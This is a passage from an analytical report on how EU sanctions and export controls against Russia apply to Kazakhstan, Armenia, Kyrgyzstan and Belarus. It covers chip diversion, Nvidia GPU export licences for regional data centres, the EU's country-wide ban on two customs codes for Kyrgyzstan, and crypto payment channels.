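Kazakh companies are a small part of the EU's list. The July package put 27 companies from outside Russia under these tighter export controls, and 14 of them were in China, including Hong Kong, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). These counts fit the evidence that the largest routes lie outside the Eurasian Economic Union, though they don't measure trade, since one company can ship more than ten others combined.

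### Whether the flow has fallen

Kazakhstan's total exports to Russia fell by 14.8% in 2025, to $8.14 billion, according to TASS's *Kazakhstan’s imports from Russia up 3.5%, exports down 14.8% in 2025*. As in 2022, the total is far too large to show a change in chip sales.

Hronika.kz's *Up to 91% of Kazakhstan’s machinery exports go to Russia* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's exports of computers, phones and transmission equipment still went mainly to Russia in 2025. Eurasianet's *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions-busting* (2026) reports that the Center for Global Civic and Political Strategies, a watchdog group in Washington, found that flows of "some" high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan grew that year. The examples include capacitors, transceivers, ball bearings and machine tools, but not processors or memory, so the finding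 does not show that chip exports rose.

Some of the trade may have moved from Kazakhstan to Uzbekistan, which is outside the union, as controls tightened. If this were the main explanation for Uzbekistan's trade, Kazakhstan's own flows should have fallen, but the study found that some of them grew. The evidence supports only the conclusion that Kazakhstan's measures have not closed the route.

### Armenia

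European exports to Armenia also rose after the invasion. In the first half of 2025, European deliveries of most major types of goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan were still well above their 2021 levels, according to *Russian and EAEU member states' foreign trade in H1 2025* (2025) by the Gaidar Institute, a Moscow research centre. This increase could have causes other than diversion, such as shoppers and companies replacing Russian suppliers. It does not show how much of the extra trade went on to Russia or how much was electronics.

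Armenia is a less convenient route than Kazakhstan because it has no border with Russia. Lorries from Armenia usually travel through Georgia, which is outside the union, so Georgian customs officers can check the goods. Chips are light enough to send by air, which avoids this check.

None of the 27 companies outside Russia that the EU placed under tighter export controls in July 2026 was Armenian. Armenia was also not among the countries that the EU's diplomatic service named in April as home to suppliers of Russia's arms industry (EEAS, *Russian energy revenues, trade, crypto and military industries targeted in 20th round*, 2026). This may mean that less is passing through Armenia, or that the EU is reluctant to penalise a country that hopes to join it.

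### Nvidia processors for data centres

Kazakhstan and Armenia are now importing AI accelerators. Fortune (2026) distinguishes these chips, which can power autonomous weapons and military supercomputers, from the "commodity-level chips" in Russian cruise missiles. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and thousands of them work together in one data centre to train and run AI models. The fear is that Russia could use diverted accelerators for military computing.

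The United States controls exports of the most advanced Nvidia GPUs. According to The Next Web's *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips*, buyers outside a small group of trusted countries need a licence, which Washington can grant or refuse as it chooses. In both Armenia and Kazakhstan, the main licence holder is Firebird, an American company that builds data centres and rents out computing power.

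Firebird's first licence for Armenia dates from 19 November 2025, according to Global Trade Alert's *US authorities reportedly approve export of NVIDIA chips to Armenia*. A second licence, for 41,000 more GPUs, followed in February 2026 during a visit by US vice president JD Vance, according to Armenpress' *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject*. The first site opened in August in the town of Hrazdan. It is designed for 6,144 GPUs, according to The Next Web's *Armenia just opened the region’s biggest AI factory*. Firebird plans to have more than 70,000 GPUs in Armenia by the end of 2027, according to NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region’s Largest AI Factory in Armenia*.

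Kazakhstan received a state supercomputer built on Nvidia's H200 processors in May 2025, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *The Most Powerful Supercomputer in Central Asia Arrives in Kazakhstan* (2025). Kazakhtelecom, the country's largest telecoms operator, has since installed 880 advanced Nvidia GPUs in Astana and Almaty. Firebird has a US licence to bring in 45,000 more for the Data Center Valley in Ekibastuz, where it plans to start commercial service in the third quarter of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Казахстан расширит мощности ИИ ЦОД на чипах NVIDIA* (2026). The $10 billion agreements signed in June 2026 set a target of 100,000 GPUs, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Data Center Valley*.

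| Advanced Nvidia GPUs | Armenia | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| In place by autumn 2026 | 6,144 (design figure for Hrazdan) | 880 at Kazakhtelecom, plus the state supercomputer |
| Firebird's US licences | First phase, then 41,000 more | 45,000 |
| Planned total | More than 70,000 | 100,000 |

Firebird plans to install about 20,000 more GPUs in Armenia than the roughly 50,000 covered by the first phase and the February licence. Washington may already have approved the rest. The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that US negotiators offered Armenia wider access to Nvidia chips to help secure its preliminary peace agreement with Azerbaijan. Washington therefore had diplomatic reasons to approve the sales, as well as a security reason to be careful.

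Nobody has published the terms of the Armenian licences, according to The Next Web, so it is unclear what Firebird must do to keep the chips out of Russia. After the first approval, Firebird's chief executive, Razmig Hovaghimian, said his company had worked out the export standards and would keep to them in other markets, according to OC Media. On the day of that approval, the US Commerce Department also approved sales to two Gulf companies, on condition that they meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. Similar conditions may apply to Firebird, but the Gulf approvals do not prove it.

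Some features of the projects should make theft harder. In Kazakhstan, Firebird's subsidiary will obtain and finance the computing equipment, while Kazakhtelecom provides power, cooling and network connections, according to Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan, Firebird Ink $10 Billion AI Deal With Nvidia Support*. So Washington can hold an American company responsible for the hardware, which it could not do with Da Group 22. Inspectors can also count the processors in a data centre, whereas a box of microcontrollers is hard to trace after one sale.

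A Russian company could rent computing time in Hrazdan or Ekibastuz over the internet, perhaps through an intermediary, without importing any chips. Neither customs controls nor a count of the processors would detect this, so Firebird would have to check who its customers are and whom they work for.

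## Kyrgyzstan and Belarus under country-wide export restrictions

When the EU sanctions a company in Almaty, European exporters can still sell to a new one there. On 23 April 2026 the EU banned the export of two types of goods to anyone in Kyrgyzstan. It already had much wider export bans on Belarus, which it considers involved in Russia's war.

### The legal test

*Council Regulation (EU) 2023/1214* (Council of the European Union, 2023) created this power, known as the anti-circumvention tool. Article 12f bans the sale of certain goods to any person or company in certain non-EU countries. An annex lists the goods and countries, and it was empty for almost three years.

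The EU can add goods to the annex only if it already bans their export to Russia, they could strengthen Russia's ability to wage war, and there is a high and continuous risk that they will reach Russia through other countries. It can add a country only if that country has "systematically and persistently failed to prevent" the re-export of those goods, despite earlier EU outreach and assistance. The EU doesn't have to prove that the country's government wanted to help Russia, or trace a shipment through a particular company, as OCCRP did with Da Group 22.

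The regulation describes a country-wide ban as a last resort, and its recitals (the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law) set out the steps that must come first. The EU begins with diplomacy and technical help. If goods keep flowing, it puts individual companies on its sanctions lists and then talks to the government again. It can consider a country-wide ban only after that, and the Commission must supply trade data showing that the earlier steps failed. The EU must also ask the government concerned for its views, and all 27 member states must agree.

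According to the law firm Noerr's *11th hour?*, the Commission had first proposed a stronger version, but EU governments did not want to alienate other countries. In the same negotiations, the governments cut a proposed list of eight Chinese companies to three, all based in Hong Kong.

Article 12f also carries over the exemptions that apply to Russia. If EU law would allow a sale of goods in the annex to Russia, for example under a licence, it allows the same sale to Kyrgyzstan on the same conditions.

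European customs officers enforce the ban when goods leave the EU, so it can stop both re-export from Kyrgyzstan and false transit, in which a lorry with Kyrgyz papers unloads in Russia. The 2023 regulation also banned sending many sensitive goods across Russia to other countries, and the EU lengthened that list in April 2026. But a ban on exports to Kyrgyzstan does not cover goods with papers for Uzbekistan.

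### Two customs codes

The first banned code, 8457 10, covers machining centres, the computer-controlled machines that cut and drill metal into precise parts. The second, 8517 62, covers machines that receive, convert and transmit voice, images or data. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), arms makers widely use machining centres, and the machines under the second code are useful for battlefield communications and for data links with drones.

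EEAS's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* calls the second group "radios", but the code also includes the switches and routers in ordinary office networks. The EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, argued in Bishkek that the goods in question are neither produced nor consumed in Kyrgyzstan, according to 24.kg's *EU Sanctions Envoy in Bishkek*. That may be nearly true of advanced machine tools, but a country of more than seven million people certainly uses routers. Kyrgyz companies can buy routers from China instead, so the cost to them may be small.

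Neither code covers chips, so a German distributor can still sell microcontrollers to a trading company in Bishkek, provided the buyer is not on a sanctions list and the distributor has no reason to think the chips are going to Russia. In Freedom for Eurasia's *SCAP and FFE call on the EU to ban exports* (2026), two campaign groups argue that integrated circuits, lasers and turbojet parts are still reaching Russia's arms industry through Kyrgyzstan. They want the EU to ban exports of all high-priority items and of any goods that previously had no market in Kyrgyzstan. They cite customs data but give no separate figures for chips.

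### What a rise of 800% means

According to the Council's April regulation, EU exports of common high-priority items to Kyrgyzstan were almost 800% higher in the first ten months of 2025 than in the period before Russia's invasion, and Kyrgyz exports of such items to Russia were 1,200% higher.

A rise of 800% takes 100 to 900, which is nine times the earlier level, and a rise of 1,200% means thirteen times. The research company Kharon's figures of "eight-fold" and "12-fold" are therefore slightly too low. Thompson dates the 800% rise from 2022, but the Council measured it from before the war, and most of 2022 came after the invasion. The recitals don't specify which pre-war months or years the Council used.

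Reports also differ on which goods the figures cover. RFE/RL's *Kyrgyzstan May Be First State Targeted Under EU Anti‑Circumvention Rules*, based on a draft, applies them to machine tools and radio equipment. The final regulation uses them for high-priority items as a whole, so the increase for the two banned codes could be larger or smaller.

The recitals give no amounts in euros. Kyrgyzstan's first deputy prime minister, Daniyar Amangeldiev, told RFE/RL that percentages can be misleading when trade starts from a very low level. He has a point, since an 800% rise could mean growth from €1 million to €9 million or from €100 million to €900 million. O'Sullivan himself said that the goods make up a tiny share of trade, but he replied that even small volumes of cheap components can go into drones and missiles.

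The percentages also don't show how much stayed in Kyrgyzstan. If the country used to import €10 million of these goods from the EU and sell €1 million of them to Russia, then after the increases it would import €90 million and sell €13 million, and €77 million would stay in the country. If it had originally sold €6 million to Russia, the same increases would bring those sales to €78 million of the €90 million. O'Sullivan's claim that traders import the goods solely for re-export could be right, but checking it requires amounts that the Council left out of the regulation.

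The EU exported $2.43 billion of goods to Kyrgyzstan in 2025, according to Trading Economics' *European Union Exports to Kyrgyzstan* (2026), which uses UN data. This included about $457 million in the machinery category, which covers machining centres, and $172 million in the electrical category, which covers the telecoms code. The banned goods therefore cannot have been worth more than about $629 million, and were probably worth far less, since the two categories also include refrigerators and mobile phones.

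WTO's *Kyrgyz Republic* puts the country's imports from the EU in 2025 at $734.9 million, about $1.7 billion (around 70%) less than the EU recorded sending. False transit would leave a gap like this, though some of the gap may come from different recording methods. The total also includes $122 million of plants and cut flowers, so it is not a measure of military trade.

### Banks and the A7 network

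An intermediary also has to get paid, and banks are harder to replace than trading companies. The United States can impose secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign banks for dealing with sanctioned parties. The EU uses transaction bans, which forbid Europeans from dealing with a particular bank. O'Sullivan said such a ban doesn't affect a bank's business inside Kyrgyzstan but effectively disconnects the bank from SWIFT, the main international system for payment messages.

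The table lists the main measures against Kyrgyz financial companies, based on accounts by 24.kg, Steptoe (a law firm) and The Times of Central Asia.

| Date | Imposed by | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK, following the US | Keremet Bank |
| August 2025 | UK, following the US | Capital Bank; the crypto exchanges Grinex and Meer |
| October 2025 | EU | Tolubay Bank; Eurasian Savings Bank |
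| November 2025 | Canada | Capital Bank; the A7 payments platform |
| April 2026 | EU | TengriCoin, the company behind Meer; further bank listings |
| July 2026 | EU | Another Kyrgyz bank |

Britain's National Crime Agency has accused Keremet of helping Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank that serves the defence sector, make payments for Russia's military industry, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU sanctions envoy arrives in Bishkek to warn Kyrgyzstan* (2026). Promsvyazbank also backs A7A5, a stablecoin (a digital token tied to the value of an ordinary currency, in this case the rouble). The Russian payments company A7 developed it with the company Old Vector. A Russian importer can exchange roubles for such a token and then trade it for another currency without a Western bank handling the payment.

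RFE/RL's Kyrgyz service estimated total A7A5 transactions at $79 billion, and other reports suggest that more than $100 billion had passed through Grinex by early 2026. Official Kyrgyz figures are much lower. *The boom in virtual assets in Kyrgyzstan* (Zielińska, 2026) puts all virtual currency transactions in 2025 at just over $31 billion, three times as much as in 2024 and well above the country's GDP. The estimates may cover different periods and platforms. None shows how much Russia bought with the money, because traders can pass the same token back and forth many times.

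Zielińska links the boom closely to Russia's efforts to get around sanctions. Crypto exchanges are also easier to replace than banks. After the EU sanctioned the Russian exchange Garantex in February 2025, its business moved to other companies, according to the April 2026 regulation. The Council concluded that listing exchanges one by one would probably lead people to set up new ones, so it banned Europeans from dealing with any crypto provider established in Russia.

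On 23 November 2026 the Commission proposed a similar step for Kyrgyzstan, barring dealings with Kyrgyz crypto providers. The proposal is part of what the Commission calls its 22nd sanctions package, though some news outlets had used that number for an EU listing of about 1,600 names in October. All 27 governments have to approve a package, which can take time. The Commission proposed the previous spring's measures on 6 February, according to Gergondet, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, and the Council adopted them eleven weeks later.

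A bank that needs access to Europe has more to lose than a trading company with one employee, and pressure on banks has sometimes worked. In April the EU removed five banks in China and Tajikistan from its list after they promised to stop helping Russia evade sanctions, according to Steptoe. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the 20th package of sanctions against Russia* says that talks with other governments made some planned listings unnecessary.

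### Bishkek's response

Kyrgyz officials objected both before and after the ban. In a 2025 speech at the UN, President Sadyr Japarov called Western sanctions on the country unjustified interference in its internal affairs. In February 2026 Amangeldiev said that Kyrgyzstan had restricted exports of weapons and sensitive goods and was consulting O'Sullivan. Ministers blamed any evasion on private traders acting without the state's approval. O'Sullivan visited Bishkek later that month and joked that his hosts were not pleased to see him.

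After the ban, Kyrgyzstan's government accused the EU of double standards and called for "depoliticized dialogue", according to Fergana News' *Kyrgyzstan accused the EU of double standards*. The government also said the EU should carry out what the two sides had agreed in talks. Japarov flew to Moscow the day after the EU's decision and later thanked Vladimir Putin for his support.

The complaint about double standards has some force. The EU has placed no country-wide ban on China or on Türkiye, which the Ifo Institute found to be the leading route for European military goods. O'Sullivan said the EU bases its decisions on trade flows, not political preference. The legal test partly answers the complaint, because it considers a government's failure to act after EU outreach as well as the size of the trade. But all 27 members have to agree, and they can do so more easily on Kyrgyzstan than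 on China. The law firm Kinstellar's *EU 20th sanctions package against Russia* (2026) notes that the EU could apply the same analysis of trade data to other countries.

The Commission maintains that the ban is not a sanction against Kyrgyzstan, but the distinction may not matter much to businesses there. The Kyrgyz economist Marat Musuraliev told RFE/RL that everyone would suffer for the profits of a few companies, and that investors would think "seven times" before investing in the country. O'Sullivan said that stopping the re-export of these goods would cost Kyrgyzstan nothing. According to bne IntelliNews, the Kyrgyz economy has grown by about 9% a year since the invasion, and analysts attribute much of this to trade with Russia. O'Sullivan and the analysts can both be right if most of the profit comes from cars, clothes and other goods that the ban does not cover.

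The Kyrgyz authorities then acted against companies on a larger scale. They suspended 50 in May 2026 and sent 19 more into liquidation in August. By 20 October they counted 52 companies closed, 57 in liquidation and more than 240 bank accounts shut. But in May the government also loosened its rules on payments, just as Western governments were trying to make it harder to pay for sanctioned goods.

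The EU held a day of sanctions training in Bishkek on 9 June for companies, banks, hauliers and crypto businesses (Bland, 2026, *EU Sanctions Seminar in Bishkek Puts Kyrgyzstan’s Russia Trade Under Scrutiny*). In July it listed three more Kyrgyz companies.

The timing suggests that the ban pushed Bishkek to do more, though O'Sullivan had already acknowledged some Kyrgyz measures in February. The 52 companies closed far outnumber the few that the EU has listed. But the totals don't show how much high-priority trade the companies handled, or whether their owners have opened new ones.

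### Trade since April

Kyrgyzstan's trade with European countries reached $1.79 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up 41.7% from a year earlier, according to Trend's *Kyrgyzstan-Europe trade turnover increases 41.7% to $1.79B in nine months* (2026). The total covers imports and exports of all goods and includes nearly four months before the EU's ban, so it does not show that the ban failed. Gold may account for some of the growth. *Kyrgyzstan Exports Recover After Sharp Fall in Gold Sales* (Kwan, 2026) reports that Kyrgyz exports to all countries rose by 19.5% in the first eight months of the year, after gold sales had plunged in 2025.

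To see whether the ban worked, analysts would need monthly figures for EU exports under the two codes to Kyrgyzstan and its neighbours. Sales to Kyrgyzstan would fall almost automatically, since the exports are now illegal, so it matters more whether sales of the same machines to Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan or Türkiye rose at the same time. If they did, the ban may have shifted the trade to those countries without reducing it.

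### Belarus

Belarus has been under EU sanctions for much longer than Kyrgyzstan. The EU's main regulation dates from May 2006, and the EU has since extended it to cover Belarus's part in the invasion of Ukraine. In February 2025 the Council of the European Union tightened the ban on exporting dual-use goods to Belarus. This ban applies to the EU's general list of dual-use goods, so it covers far more than the two codes banned for Kyrgyzstan. The EU also didn't have to show that Belarus had failed to stop re-exports.

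The EU has a practical reason to extend its Russia measures to Belarus, because goods move freely between the two countries and a ban covering only Russia would be easy to evade.

The April 2026 package changed the rules for both countries. The EU copied its new Russia measures on trade, crypto-assets, cybersecurity services and the legal protection of European companies into its Belarus sanctions, according to Kinstellar, and extended those sanctions until 28 February 2027. It also banned services directly related to tourism in Belarus. The Commission says the EU copies provisions only "where relevant", so the two sets of rules do not match exactly and exporters still have to check the Belarus rules separately.

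Belarus also makes military goods. The EU's April package added three names to the Belarus list that are connected with the country's arms industry and President Alexander Lukashenko's government. One was a Chinese state-owned company that helps produce Belarusian military goods, the first of its kind on the list, according to the EEAS. The package also listed 16 companies from Belarus, China, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and the United Arab Emirates for supplying dual-use goods or weapons systems to Russia's arms industry. An export ban can keep European machines and parts from a Belarusian factory, but it cannot stop the factory from selling its products to Russia.

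Belarusian buyers can use the same routes as Russian buyers, through trading companies in Almaty or Bishkek. The effectiveness of the EU's ban on Belarus therefore depends partly on what Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan do.
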